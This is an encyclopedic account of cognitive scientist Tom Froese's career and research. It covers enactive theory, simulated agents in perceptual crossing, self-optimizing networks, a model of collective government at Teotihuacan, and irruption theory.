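# Tom Froese: career, collaborators and main works in enactive cognitive science

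## Training at Reading and Sussex: from robot models to the enactive approach

Tom Froese is a cognitive scientist who studies how life, mind and social interaction depend on one another. He is an associate professor at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) in Japan, where he heads the Embodied Cognitive Science Unit. Most of his work belongs to the enactive approach, the view that cognition is the activity of a living, embodied agent engaging with its world, and not computation over internal representations. According to his current OIST staff profile, he also edited the journal *Adaptive Behavior* from 2017 to 2025 and received a 2021 award from the International Society for Artificial Life for the outstanding paper of the decade 2006–2016.

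Froese took a Master of Engineering in computer science and cybernetics at the University of Reading in 2004 and then did his doctorate at the University of Sussex. An older OIST staff page, also titled *Tom Froese*, lists his later posts. He was a postdoctoral researcher at Sussex's Sackler Centre for Consciousness Science in 2010, at the University of Tokyo from 2010 to 2012, and at the National Autonomous University of Mexico (UNAM) from 2012. He became a principal investigator at UNAM in 2014 and moved to OIST in 2019.

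Early on, Froese was interested in what cognitive science could learn from robots. In a 2007 chapter (abstract on PhilPeople), he argued that results from AI research had helped move cognitive science towards "embodied-embedded" theories, in which the body and its surroundings play a part in cognition. He described enactivism as a more radical version of those theories, centred on autonomous agency and lived subjectivity.

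### The enactive vocabulary, in one bacterium

A bacterium takes in sugar and other molecules and builds its own enzymes and membrane from them. The membrane holds the enzymes together, which lets the reactions continue, and the reactions rebuild the membrane. The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela called this circular self-production autopoiesis. Stapleton and Froese (2016), in *The Enactive Philosophy of Embodiment*, contrast it with a tornado, which keeps its shape for a while but presumably only rearranges air and dust that already exist. They offer this as a rule of thumb and admit that the distinction is not quite so simple.

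Varela also wanted a definition that would cover more than chemistry, so he called a system autonomous if its processes depend on one another for their existence and together form a recognizable unit. In *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007) specify that every process in the system must be made possible in part by other processes of the same system. The bacterium meets this condition even though it also needs sugar from outside. If its reactions stop, the membrane decays and the bacterium ceases to exist. Enactivists call the bacterium precarious because, unlike a stone, it cannot last by doing nothing.

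A cell could be autopoietic, or self-producing, and still survive only as long as its surroundings happened to supply everything it needed. In 2005, Ezequiel Di Paolo, a Sussex researcher who became Froese's main collaborator there, therefore added the requirement of adaptivity. When an adaptive organism nears the limits of what it can survive, it distinguishes changes that lead towards those limits from changes that lead away, and acts to reverse the dangerous ones. A bacterium does this when it swims elsewhere because sugar is running low.

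An adaptive organism also engages in sense-making. Sugar, for example, is food only for an organism whose metabolism needs it. Encounters are good or bad for the bacterium according to how they affect its own continued existence, so it has a minimal perspective. Di Paolo and colleagues stress that the organism takes part in producing meaning by moving and acting, rather than collecting information and assembling an inner picture.

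In *Sociality and the life–mind continuity thesis* (2009), Froese and Di Paolo state the thesis as the claim that mind is prefigured in life and belongs to life. The thesis does not by itself imply that bacteria feel anything. The philosopher Evan Thompson treats that as a separate question in *Could all life be sentient* (2025), because being able to feel involves pleasantness or unpleasantness, while merely responding to a stimulus does not.

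### The Sussex group and its method

The University of Sussex lists Froese as a member of its Centre for Computational Neuroscience and Robotics, where he was working by 2007. Researchers there built things to study minds. Inman Harvey, whose selection procedure Froese used in his simulations, wrote in *Evolution and the Origins of the Rational* that he and his colleagues investigate basic ideas about cognition by creating working artefacts that show basic cognitive abilities. Froese and Harvey were still publishing together in 2023, when they co-authored a paper on behaviour and the origin of organisms, listed in Harvey's *Publications by Inman Harvey*.

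Froese worried in those years that artificial life (the study of life through artificial models of it) used its central term, "autonomy", loosely. In their review *Autonomy*, Froese and his fellow Sussex researchers Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) found no agreement in the field on what the term meant. They separated behavioural autonomy, which a robot has when it acts without its experimenter's guidance, from constitutive autonomy, which a system has only if it produces and maintains its own identity under precarious conditions. A bacterium has both, while the Sussex robots had at most behavioural autonomy. This distinction matters throughout Froese's work with simulations.

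The group's main tool was evolutionary robotics, in which artificial selection designs the controller of a real or simulated robot. Froese and Di Paolo used it in *Stability of Coordination Requires Mutuality of Interaction in a Model of Embodied Agents* (2008) to study a problem raised by a 1985 experiment. Murray and Trevarthen had let two-month-old infants interact with their mothers over a live video link. When a recording of the mother's earlier behaviour replaced the live picture, the infants became distressed or withdrew. Some psychologists had concluded that infants have an innate module for detecting whether a partner is responding to them. Froese and Di Paolo asked whether the same breakdown would appear in agents without such a module.

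In their model, two identical agents, each 40 units wide, face each other on an endless line and can move only left or right. Each has a single sensor, which is on when the centres of the two agents are less than 20 units apart and off otherwise. The signal carries no information about the partner's direction or speed.

Next came the controller, a continuous-time recurrent neural network with just three nodes. Each node follows the equation

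τᵢ dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ zⱼ + S Iᵢ, where zⱼ = 1 / (1 + exp(−yⱼ − bⱼ)).

Here yᵢ is the activation of node i, τᵢ sets how slowly it changes, wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from node j, and bⱼ is a fixed bias. The sensor reading Iᵢ is 1 or 0, and S amplifies it. One node drives movement to the left and another drives movement to the right. Since activation fades gradually and feeds back through the connections, the response to a touch also depends on what happened earlier.

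The parameters were then set by artificial selection over 5,000 generations. The computer started with 40 random sets of parameters, picked two sets at a time, tested each in a pair of clones, and replaced the loser with a slightly mutated copy of the winner. A pair scored well if its last crossing took place far from the starting point, and only the worst of 15 noisy trials counted. Nobody programmed a strategy, and a trivial one such as "always go left" would have failed, because the agents face opposite ways and would have moved apart.

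The best pair found each other with a short sweep to one side and back, then travelled together, touching and separating at fairly regular intervals. Their mean score over 150 trials was 268. Froese and Di Paolo then recorded one agent's movements during the most successful trial and played them back to a live partner that started from the same state. The mean score over 150 of these trials was 19. In live interaction each agent gives way slightly after a contact, but the recording does not, so the contacts grow longer until a motor node of the live agent reaches its maximum and no longer responds to touch. The live agent eventually falls behind and moves off in the opposite direction.

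Froese and Di Paolo concluded that the agents' behaviour produces the interaction while the interaction makes that behaviour possible, so the breakdown cannot come from a detector inside either agent. They called the model purely conceptual and did not deny that infants may be able to detect a responsive partner. Their caution was justified, because the playback tests used the fittest agent from four evolutionary runs, which had evolved without ever encountering an unresponsive partner. The result shows that such a breakdown can happen without a detector, but finding out whether infants have one requires experiments on infants.

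### Perceptual crossing

A task for adults offered a closer match between model and experiment. Auvray, Lenay and Stewart sat two blindfolded people at computers and let each move a cursor along a shared one-dimensional loop, 600 units long. Whenever a cursor met something, the person moving it felt a touch on the finger, which was the same whatever the cursor had met. Each cursor could meet three things, all four units wide: the partner's cursor, a stationary object, and a "shadow" that copied the partner's movements at a distance of 48 units. Participants had to click when they thought they had met the other person. The only difference between partner and shadow was that the partner felt the contact too.

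After any single touch, people were about as likely to click if they had met their partner's shadow as if they had met the partner. Pairs still solved the task because partners met each other far more often than they met the shadows. If Ann scans Ben's shadow, Ben feels nothing and keeps searching, so the shadow moves away with him. Contact lasts only when Ann touches Ben's cursor, because both of them feel it and turn back for more.

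Di Paolo, Rohde and Iizuka had already modelled the task at Sussex in *Sensitivity to social contingency or stability of interaction?* (2007). Froese and Di Paolo rebuilt it with much simpler agents, eventually cutting the network to three nodes. They rewarded closeness on a scale from 0 to 1, on which agents that circle the loop without reacting to anything score 0.5. Across all combinations of starting positions, the evolved agents scored between 0.60 and 0.96, averaging 0.87. The agents relied on a delay of 25 time units between a touch and its effect on the network, and when the delay fell below 20 they could no longer distinguish each other from the fixed object.

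At first the agents seemed to solve the problem individually, by timing their contacts. In a typical trial the third pass over the fixed object lasted 116 time steps, compared with 56 for the third pass over the partner, which was moving the other way. When Froese and Di Paolo shrank the object just before the third pass, the agents stayed trapped at it. When they enlarged the agents' bodies, the partners drifted apart.

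The researchers swapped the agents' sensor inputs, so each network received the touches detected by the other agent's sensor. This broke the normal link between an agent's own movements and what it sensed, but the average score remained 0.87. Both sensors switch on together during mutual contact, so the swap made no difference at the crucial moment and the agents could still establish an interaction.

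They also rewarded agents for staying near the partner's *shadow*, which set the agents' goal against the interaction. Evolution from scratch failed. When they started instead from the successful agents of the original task, nearly 5,000 further generations produced agents that averaged 0.80 on the new measure but still kept falling back into mutual crossing. Froese and Di Paolo took this as a case of an interaction sustaining itself against the goals of its participants. The evidence is weaker than in the swapped-sensor test, because the starting agents had already evolved to cross and their descendants may have kept doing so partly because they inherited the behavior.

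Finally, Froese and Di Paolo looked inside the network for the timer and found no threshold for contact length. With a timer, the agents should have separated after contacts longer than about 105 steps and stayed together after shorter ones, but in one trial they separated after a contact of only 64 steps. The two motor nodes switch at different speeds in different states, so the effect of each touch depends on earlier touches, which the partner has helped to produce. Froese and Di Paolo warned more generally that if a plausible guess about the inner workings of a three-node network can be wrong, guesses about human brains based on human behaviour deserve suspicion.

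The studies became part of a broader debate about whether social cognition happens inside individuals. In *Interaction and Social Cognition*, Michael and Overgaard list them among the follow-ups to Auvray's experiment, which they describe as a particularly prominent contribution to research on interaction.

### How interaction could make an agent

If mind is continuous with life, the concepts that apply to a bacterium should extend to a person planning a holiday, but critics had long doubted that they could. Froese and Di Paolo called this problem the "cognitive gap" in their 2009 paper on sociality, and argued that much of its apparent size came from the habit of studying agents one at a time. Their systemic argument was that interaction widens what even very simple agents can do, as it did for the pairs on the line. Their other argument drew on phenomenology, the philosophical study of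 experience. They argued that adult human perception, in particular our ability to see an object as detached from our immediate concerns, depends on other people. A person can see sugar as simply an object, for example, whereas to a bacterium it is only ever food.

De Jaegher and Froese (2009) took this argument further in *On the Role of Social Interaction in Individual Agency*. They give the example of two people who meet in a narrow corridor and keep stepping to the same side, blocking each other although each wants only to get past. The matching steps keep the encounter going, which leads to more matching steps. In their view, this satisfies Varela's definition of autonomy, with the network here made up of coordinated movements between people. The encounter has no point of view of its own, and it counts as social only while both people remain autonomous.

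The next step in the argument is that agents make sense of the world by moving, and two agents' movements can become coordinated without sophisticated reasoning, so their sense-making can become coordinated too. De Jaegher and Di Paolo had named this participatory sense-making in 2007. Its effects may outlast the encounter. For example, an infant reaches for a toy that is too far away and a parent hands it over. After many repetitions, the failed grasp becomes a request, and later a pointing gesture. Interaction can also limit what people are able to do, as when parents and teenagers fall into hostile exchanges that neither side can easily stop.

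These examples give limited support to the claim that interaction *constitutes* agents and does not merely affect them. The pointing example looks like ordinary cause and effect, since the parent helped to bring about a skill that the child now has. The simulations give better support, because the oscillating behaviour exists only while the partner responds. But only that pattern of behaviour depends on the partner. The agent itself, whose existence is supposed to be in question, keeps running without a partner.

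### Nothing at stake

That weakness leads to the most serious objection to using simulations in enactive research. A simulated agent cannot starve, because its network persists whatever it does, and its success matters only to the experimenter who wrote the scoring rule. De Jaegher and Froese conceded that no existing robot was an agent in their sense, since robots can conform to norms but do not generate any. In the same year, Froese and Tom Ziemke worked out what this meant for AI in "Enactive artificial intelligence".

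Alvaro Moreno's group in San Sebastián had objected that evolutionary robotics will never produce agency like that of living things, because the parts of a simulation are inert, whereas those of a living cell are chemically active and combine to yield new kinds of activity. In a December report, *Can evolutionary robotics generate simulation models of autopoiesis?*, Froese and Di Paolo (2008) accepted that the method is not the way to synthesize life, but replied that a model can be instructive even if it leaves out something essential. They also pointed to the nervous system, which metabolism builds and feeds but whose activity may form a partly independent domain with its own autonomy. A simulation might capture that domain without any chemistry.

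The method itself still had a problem. Selection acts on individuals, so the experimenter has to decide in advance what the agent is, whereas a constitutively autonomous system must determine that for itself. Froese and Di Paolo proposed calling the evolved items components rather than agents. Experimenters could then evolve the components for useful properties and check, case by case, whether a self-constituting system appears among them.

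Froese and Di Paolo tested their own model of the two coordinating partners against Varela's definition. The model seemed to meet the requirement of a mutually dependent network, since the oscillations of the two components depend on each other and vanish during playback, but not the requirement of a recognizable unity. The pair has nothing else in its world to interact with, and its movement along the line has no clear bearing on whether the pattern survives. They therefore judged that the model fell short of constitutive autonomy, and suggested adding background components from which a system would have to distinguish itself. After the Artificial Life XI conference rejected the work both as a paper and as an abstract, they released it as a Sussex report.

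In their answer, they defend simulation as a tool. They say the Sussex models can show how coordination arises between two systems, but concede that the models contain no sense-making, because the simulated systems, unlike people, have no stake in the outcome. Froese's papers with the neuroscientist Anil Seth, which appear in the University of Sussex's *Tom Froese* list, cover methods for checking people's reports of their own experience and the Enactive Torch, a touch-based device for studying perception. After his year at the Sackler Centre, he went to Tokyo, where he took up the perceptual crossing task with human participants.

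## Tokyo and Mexico City: experiments on social perception and models of collective order

Froese went to Tokyo in 2010 on a fellowship from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science. He joined the laboratory of Takashi Ikegami, who works on artificial life, and began to run experiments with people. Until then, his own evidence about social interaction had come mostly from simulated agents, which cannot report whether they notice anyone. In 2012 he moved to UNAM in Mexico City, where he worked among complexity researchers and shifted from studying pairs to studying whole populations. According to OIST, the question of how interactions with others transform the agents involved guides his work at every scale, from the origins of life to large societies.

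### Seventeen pairs in Tokyo

In the original perceptual crossing experiment, partners found each other but were as likely to click after touching a shadow as after touching a person. Critics concluded that the interaction, rather than anything in the participants' minds, accounted for their success, since clicks at random times would have scored about as well. Froese and Di Paolo suspected that the task was at fault, because each person had to detect the other alone and had no reason to act jointly. Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami therefore repeated the experiment as a team game in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans* (2014). Hiroyuki Iizuka, who had already modelled the task with Di Paolo, built the touch interface.

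Thirty-four volunteers formed 17 pairs. Partners sat on either side of a temporary wall, wearing headphones that played noise. Each moved the cursor with a trackball and felt contacts through a small vibrating motor held in the hand. The loop and its objects were the same as before, except that the shadow now moved at a distance of 150 units from the partner. The experimenters told players to help each other, without saying how, and asked each team to choose a name for the tournament. Each pair played 15 one-minute rounds, and each player could click once per round. A correct click added a point to the team's score, a wrong one subtracted a point, and nobody learned the score until the study was over.

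Half of the players were at least 92% accurate. As in earlier studies, they touched their partners far more often than anything else, but this time a single touch of the partner was also nearly twice as likely to lead to a click as a touch of the shadow.

| What the cursor touched | Contacts | Clicks | Clicks per 100 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | 28,996 | 338 | 1.17 |
| Partner's shadow | 5,046 | 33 | 0.65 |
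| Fixed object | 5,621 | 11 | 0.20 |

Froese and colleagues credited the cooperative instructions, but they had no control group playing under the old ones. They had also limited players to one click per round, which gives people a reason to wait until they are sure.

The players' clicks are evidence that partners became aware of each other *together*. Both players clicked correctly in 131 of the 255 rounds, and only one did in 76. When both were right, they most often clicked within two seconds of each other, although neither could feel the other's click. Short delays between clicks were rarer when the researchers randomly paired clicks from different rounds, so the players were not simply clicking at a favourite point in the minute.

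After each round in which they clicked, players rated how clearly they had experienced their partner, from 1 (no experience) to 4 (clear experience). Ratings averaged 3.11 when both players clicked correctly, 2.75 when only the player giving the rating did, and 2.89 when that player clicked wrongly. Ratings were significantly higher when both were correct than when only the rater was (p = 0.001), but the difference between both being correct and the rater being wrong fell just short of significance (p = 0.072). Correctly locating the partner did not by itself make players experience the partner more clearly.

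Turn-taking followed a similar pattern. For the ten seconds before each click, the researchers calculated

TT = 4 C₁C₂ / T²,

where C₁ is the time during which only the first player moved, C₂ the time during which only the second did, and T the total. Perfect alternation gives 1, and the score is 0 if either player never moves alone. It averaged 0.23 before joint successes, 0.14 before solitary ones and 0.11 before wrong clicks.

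These significance tests treat every click as independent, although each player contributed about eleven, so they probably overstate the certainty of the result. One player also had a large effect on it, clicking 11 times, always correctly and usually together with the partner, but reporting no experience of the partner each time. Without that player, joint successes do receive significantly higher ratings than wrong clicks. Froese, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues (2020), in *The Feeling Is Mutual*, again linked clear perception of a partner to mutual rather than one-sided recognition. However, a four-point scale captures little of what players felt. Wagemann, Zapata-Fonseca and colleagues (2025), in *Dancing together in virtual space*, noted that nobody had yet studied players' first-person experience systematically.

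### Constitutes, or only enables?

The title of the Tokyo paper claims that interaction is sometimes part of social cognition. This is a stronger claim than saying that interaction enables social cognition, in the way that daylight enables a person to read a book without being part of the reading.

The experiment removed one weakness of earlier work. Lenay and Stewart had attached a different sound to each object, so people could pick out their partner by noticing which moving sound came up most often. In Tokyo, only the interaction could distinguish the partner from the shadow, so players depended on it. The weaker reading explains this equally well. A partner who stops when I move and moves when I stop gives me evidence that a shadow can't, and from that evidence my brain alone may identify my partner. Since contact is mutual, both players get this evidence at about the same time, which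 would also produce nearly simultaneous clicks. Random pairing of the clicks rules out a shared sense of time, but not this explanation.

Individual cases also count against the stronger reading, because turn-taking, at least as measured here, is neither necessary nor enough for the experience. The player who felt nothing took turns better than average. Another wrote "She is alive!" after the sixth round and gave the top rating despite a turn-taking score of zero.

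Froese had already given a more theoretical defence in Mexico. Critics of the idea that minds extend beyond the brain speak of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", the mistake of treating whatever affects a cognitive system as part of it. In *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013) proposed in reply that a process belongs to a system if it enables, and is enabled by, at least one other process in that system. A live partner meets this criterion, but a recording does not, because nothing the agent does can change it. They also argued mathematically that a smooth dynamical system with fewer than three variables cannot behave chaotically on its own, so if an agent with such a small network becomes chaotic when it interacts with another, the explanation must include the interaction.

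The argument shows that two interacting agents can form one dynamical system, but a critic can accept this and still deny that everything in the system is part of one agent's perception. The Tokyo results support the claim that interaction enables people to perceive each other. The further claim that interaction constitutes their perception depends on accepting the criterion.

### Settle, learn, reset, repeat

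In Mexico, Froese worked with a procedure that Watson and colleagues had introduced in 2009 as "self-modeling". He preferred the term "self-optimization" for the characteristically enactive reason that the network contains no explicit model of itself, as Zarco and Froese explain in *Self-Optimization in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018).

The procedure starts with a Hopfield network, in which every node is either +1 or −1 and a weight wᵢⱼ connects each pair of nodes. A positive weight favours agreement and a negative weight favours disagreement. First, all nodes take random values. The network then settles: one node at a time adopts the sign of its weighted input, Σⱼ wᵢⱼsⱼ, until nothing changes. Next it learns the settled state by a small adjustment to every weight,

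wᵢⱼ → wᵢⱼ + r sᵢsⱼ,

which strengthens connections between nodes that agree and weakens or reverses those between nodes that disagree. Finally, the nodes take new random values, the weights stay as they are, and the cycle repeats.

Six people in two groups of three vote yes (+1) or no (−1). Connections have weight 1 within a group and 0.1 between groups, so everyone would be best off with a unanimous vote. If group A votes yes and group B votes no, each member of A receives 2 from the rest of her group and −0.3 from the other group, for a total of 1.7, and keeps voting yes. Each member of B receives −1.7 and keeps voting no, so the network stays split.

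Suppose A starts with two yes votes and one no, while everyone in B votes no. If the dissenter in A reconsiders first, her two colleagues persuade her, and the groups end up split, with A voting yes and B voting no. If one of the other two reconsiders first, her colleagues' votes cancel out, so the −0.3 from B changes her vote to no, and all of A ends up voting no. Over all 64 starting positions, with people reconsidering in random order, the network reaches unanimity seven times out of eight.

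If r is 0.01 and all weights are capped at 1, each unanimous vote raises the connections between the groups by 0.01 and each split lowers them as much, for an average gain of 0.0075 per cycle. A split can last only while three of these connections together are weaker than two connections within a group, which means each must be below two-thirds. They pass that value after about 76 cycles, and from then on every starting position leads to unanimity. Learning has to be slow because, with r at 0.2, a single split in the first cycle would lower the connections between the groups from 0.1 to −0.1, and the network would probably learn disagreement.

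In a larger network, the groups may never all agree during learning. But the connection between any two groups that agree more often than not still grows, and the network can reach a solution it has never visited, though not necessarily the best one. Weber, Guckelsberger and Froese (2025) point out in *Untapped Potential in Self-Optimization of Hopfield Networks* that the outcome depends on the initial weights and the learning rate.

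Zarco and Froese extended the procedure to continuous-time networks of the kind that had controlled the Sussex agents. In these networks, node A may influence node B more than B influences A, and a node may act on itself. They tested 30-node networks with 1,000 resets each. In modular networks with asymmetric connections, the share of satisfied connections rose from 62.1% to 72.3%. In networks with random asymmetric connections, it rose only from 57.2% to 58.2%, since there was little structure to learn. None of these networks controlled a body, so using self-optimization in a robot remained a plan.

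### Could Teotihuacan have done without a king?

Teotihuacan, in central Mexico, grew rapidly from about 100 AD and soon had at least 80,000 inhabitants. Many archaeologists take its huge pyramids, the shared orientation of its buildings and the human burials in its monuments as evidence of strong rulers. Yet decades of excavation have found no royal tomb, and the city's art contains no royal portraits or scenes of one person subjugating another. Volcanic eruptions could explain why so many people moved there without being forced. Froese, the UNAM complexity researcher Carlos Gershenson and the Teotihuacan archaeologist Linda Manzanilla argued in *Can Government Be Self-Organized?* (2014) that scholars neglect collective government mainly because they cannot see how it would have worked.

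Their model consists of 22 complexes of three temples each, which some archaeologists regard as neighbourhood centres. Each temple has one representative, so the model has 66 nodes, each choosing between two options. Connections have a weight of 1 between representatives of the same complex and 0.01 between all others, so the six-person example above is close to a small version of the city model. Each representative selfishly picks the option, and adjusts the connections, that benefit them most at that moment. In this model, these adjustments amount to the learning rule above. The resets stand for communal rituals that suspend everyday norms, perhaps with the help of intoxicants.

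Only 64 of 20,000 random starts ended in full consensus without learning, compared with 19,993 of 20,000 after 200 rituals with learning. The researchers then grouped the complexes into the city's four districts and made connections within districts stronger than those between them. Full consensus followed only 7,544 times out of 20,000, because whole neighbourhoods or districts did not join it. Froese and colleagues linked this to signs that parts of Teotihuacan became more self-contained before its collapse.

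Under the model's assumptions, coordination on this scale does not require someone in charge. But those assumptions leave out much of what makes collective government hard. The researchers called their selfish representatives a worst case for collective action, yet these representatives benefit only from agreement and have nothing to gain from letting others do the work. *Modeling collective rule at ancient Teotihuacan as a complex adaptive system* (Froese and Manzanilla, 2018) is clearer about this and distinguishes such coordination from cooperation, which typically requires someone to give something up. The 2014 paper suggests that two rituals a year would have produced a stable consensus in 38 years, but the number of rituals needed depends on a learning rate that the researchers chose, so the model does not establish dates.

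It would also be hard to use the model to decide whether kings or councils ruled the city. The model implies large public rituals, which either could have held. In their 2018 extension, Froese and Manzanilla found that adding hierarchy to the divided city improved coordination only when combined with ritual, a result that would fit a city led by priests as well as one led by equals. They describe the model as a conceptual tool and say that a lack of data made a realistic one impossible.

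Excavation therefore has to settle the archaeological debate. In *Archaeology Is Flipping the Script on What We Know About Ancient Mesoamerica*, Carballo and Feinman argue that cooperative governments were at least as common in the region as despotic ones. By contrast, *Organizational complexity and demographic scale in primary states* cites the archaeologist George Cowgill's argument that the area had entrenched social ranks and bureaucratic offices by the last century BC. Such ranks and offices fit poorly with a network of equals, though they do not prove that there was a king.

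### When sense-making breaks down

Froese also edited a book on disruption with the philosopher Massimiliano Cappuccio, *Enactive Cognition at the Edge of Sense-Making* (2014). The editors asked how enactivists can account for experiences that make no sense if cognition is sense-making. Contributors wrote about topics including quantum paradoxes, schizophrenic delusions and gender. Juan González's chapter on peyote rituals among the Wixárica of west-central Mexico is the closest to the Teotihuacan model. He argues that taking peyote under a shaman's guidance disrupts a person's habitual ways of thinking so that they can be reorganized for the better.

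Vörös (2017), in *Wrestling with the Absurd*, found the book rewarding but loosely held together. He agreed with an earlier reviewer, Nathaniel Barrett, that only one contributor, Michael Beaton, directly addressed the editors' questions. Vörös thought the editors had misread Heidegger. They attributed the strangeness of the world in anxiety to excessive reflection, but for Heidegger anxiety itself reveals that strangeness, and reflection is one way of fleeing from it. His most damaging complaint for an enactivist volume was that most contributors had overlooked Varela's description of living beings as driven by something they lack, which had already made the threat of non-sense part of sense-making from the start.

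### A genetic code without inheritance

In his 2018 model of the genetic code, Froese applied his question about interaction to the time before modern cells. Cells read genetic instructions in three-letter words called codons, most of which stand for one of 20 amino acids. Nearly all life uses the same code, in which similar codons tend to stand for similar amino acids, so many misreadings do little harm. Natural selection could have favoured such a code, but selection requires reliable inheritance, which seems to require a good code. The microbiologist Carl Woese suggested that early protocells exchanged parts so freely that they arrived at a shared code before separate lineages existed.

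In *Horizontal transfer of code fragments between protocells*, Froese, Campos and colleagues (2018) tested this idea with a method from research on the evolution of language. Each simulated protocell has a small neural network that assigns amino acids to codons. In every step, one protocell passes ten of its assignments to another, with occasional errors, and the receiver adjusts its code to match them more closely. No protocell reproduces or dies. After tens of thousands of exchanges, the best codes included all 20 amino acids and withstood errors about as well as the real genetic code.

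After 100,000 exchanges, however, the protocells' codes still differed on about 17 of the 64 codons on average. They also lacked some regularities of the real genetic code, such as the link between a U in the second position and water-repelling amino acids. Part of the codes' robustness came from the researchers' assumption that errors in transfer favour similar amino acids for similar codons.

The larger gap is in the chemistry. *Screening for Primordial RNA–Peptide Interactions Using High-Density Peptide Arrays* raises the objection that genes could hardly pass between cells with different translation machinery. Froese and colleagues avoid part of this problem by having protocells exchange pieces of the machinery itself, but they do not know how a receiver would have rebuilt its code around those pieces, and their model assumes this step without explaining it. Their simulation shows that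 a robust code could emerge without inheritance if protocells had some way to rebuild their codes.

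## Okinawa: the research unit and irruption theory

In Okinawa, Froese moved from asking how people affect each other to asking how a person's intentions can affect their own body. His answer is irruption theory. According to OIST, his Embodied Cognitive Science Unit uses the theory as a common framework for combining philosophy, computer modelling and experiments on people.

Ekaterina Sangati led one of the unit's main experiments on perception, and Stephen Estelle was first author of the paper on its device for studying pairs. The doctoral student Georgii Karelin and Froese's former host in Tokyo, Takashi Ikegami, have helped to develop irruption theory. OIST's *ECSU updates (July 2026)* and *ECSU updates (September 2026)* announce two new postdoctoral researchers, the experimental psychologist Ann Huang and the philosopher John Sykes. OIST's *Publications* page also lists surveys of how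 people in Britain, Japan and Mexico experienced the COVID-19 pandemic, and studies of how bees move inside a hive.

Besides editing *Adaptive Behavior*, Froese chairs the International Conference on Embodied Cognitive Science (ECogS), a series he started in 2020. OIST says his 2021 award for the outstanding paper of the decade recognized his contribution to artificial-life approaches to AI, but it does not name the paper. The most likely candidate is his 2009 article with Ziemke, "Enactive artificial intelligence", which fits both the description and the period.

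### Does it help to move your own hand?

Enactivists hold that people perceive by acting. This seems to imply that someone who controls an exploratory movement perceives better, or at least differently, than someone whose hand a machine moves along the same path. Earlier experiments could not settle this because people or animals that lost control of their movements usually also lost the normal match between movement and sensation, and either loss could have impaired their perception.

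The Enactive Torch offered a way to separate the two. It is a hand-held sensor that converts the distance to the nearest object into vibration, like a cane that does not need to touch anything. In *Where Is the Action in Perception?*, Froese and Ortiz-Garin (2020) fixed two torches to a single sliding bar. One person moved the bar while another rested a hand on the second torch and moved with it. Seventy blindfolded volunteers, recruited in Mexico City, worked in 35 pairs and judged which of two objects, 5 and 8 cm wide, was wider. Across 60 trials per pair, Froese and Ortiz-Garin found no evidence that controlling the movement helped. However, several volunteers said afterwards that they had used strategies that did not rely on spatial perception, so the task may not have tested what it was meant to.

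In Okinawa, a robot arm replaced the bar. In *Uncovering the Role of Intention in Active and Passive Perception*, Sangati, Lobo and colleagues (2023) had active participants guide the robot arm, with the torch attached, over a hidden rectangle for ten seconds. The robot then replayed each movement for a passive participant, who let their own arm relax. After each of 72 trials, participants drew a line to show how wide or how high the rectangle was. The instructions named the relevant dimension in advance in some trials and were only to explore the object in others.

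The 13 active participants did no better than the 13 passive ones, although a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups this small. When participants knew what to look for, the lengths they drew followed the real sizes more closely (p < 0.01), and their repeated estimates of the same size varied less (p < 0.05). OIST summarized the result as showing that having the right intention is what matters.

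A simpler explanation is that a better path may have improved everyone's estimates, with the intention contributing nothing beyond shaping that path. People who were asked about width mostly swept the torch from side to side, whereas people without a specific goal moved it in both directions. The robot passed these paths on to the passive participants, who had received the same instructions as their active partners. Replaying a side-to-side path to people who had been told only to explore would test this explanation.

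Both experiments tested whether control over movement improves perception. They did not test irruption theory, which concerns the predictability of brain and body, but their results fit a pattern the theory is meant to explain. Embodied cognition researchers had expected a person's involvement to improve performance, but it often did not. Froese proposed that they look for disorder instead.

### From wanting to stretch to stretching

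Suppose Ann's back is stiff and she stretches her arms to relieve it. A neuroscientist could trace the movement back through her muscles and nerves to earlier activity in her brain. If that chain of physical causes is complete, it is hard to see what her wish for relief contributed.

Enactivists usually answer that the wish belongs to the whole organism, whose overall pattern of activity constrains its parts. Froese (2023), in *Irruption Theory*, objects that this only moves the problem up a level. If the overall pattern is physical and fully accounts for the behavior, it makes no difference that the pattern is also a *wish*. He extends this criticism to Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher's account of value, and to artificial-life models in which researchers label part of a diagram "value" without changing how the model runs.

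Froese starts again from three axioms:

1. *Motivational efficacy*: an agent's motivations, as such, make a difference to the material processes behind its behaviour.
2. *Incomplete materiality*: nobody can measure how motivations, as such, make that difference.
3. *Underdetermined materiality*: the material processes do not fully determine the behaviour.

Froese bases the first axiom on everyday experience and the second on the fact that recordings of a body show only physical activity. For the third, he chooses to reject determinism, appealing to quantum physics for support.

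If a person's wish changes what their body does, and instruments register only physical events, the change must appear to lack a sufficient physical cause. Even an observer who knew everything about the body's past would predict its next state less well than usual. Froese calls this added unpredictability an irruption. His working hypothesis is that the more motivated an activity is, the less its material basis determines it.

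To measure irruptions, he turns to entropy, which expresses uncertainty as a number. Given a record of the past, the uncertainty about the next state *x* is

H = −Σ p(x | past) log₂ p(x | past).

H is 0.47 bits if Ann's earlier brain activity makes one of two possible next states 90% likely, and 0.88 bits if it makes that state only 70% likely. Froese expects H to rise like this when Ann acts on her wish.

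The disturbance presumably begins on a very small scale, since physiologists would otherwise have noticed it. Her body therefore has to amplify it. Froese points to chaotic systems, and to signs that brain activity is in a state where small changes sometimes spread widely. But even an amplified irruption cannot steer her arms. It loosens her present posture, and her body, shaped by all the times she has stretched before, settles into a new one.

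This last step relies on the self-optimization model from Froese's years in Mexico. In "From autopoiesis to self-optimization" (2023), he, Weber, Shpurov and Ikegami had used that model to explain adaptivity. As Froese recounts, an organism must open itself to outside energy to avoid starving, but also close itself off to keep its structure from dissolving. They compared opening with the model's resets and closing with its return to a stable state. Irruption theory adds the organism's own motivations as a source of the resets.

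In 2026 Froese reviewed a new edition of Varela's *Principles of Biological Autonomy* for *Phenomenology and the Cognitive Sciences*. According to OIST, he reads the book as a thought experiment that pushes the closure of self-producing systems until it fails, restoring the world's independence.

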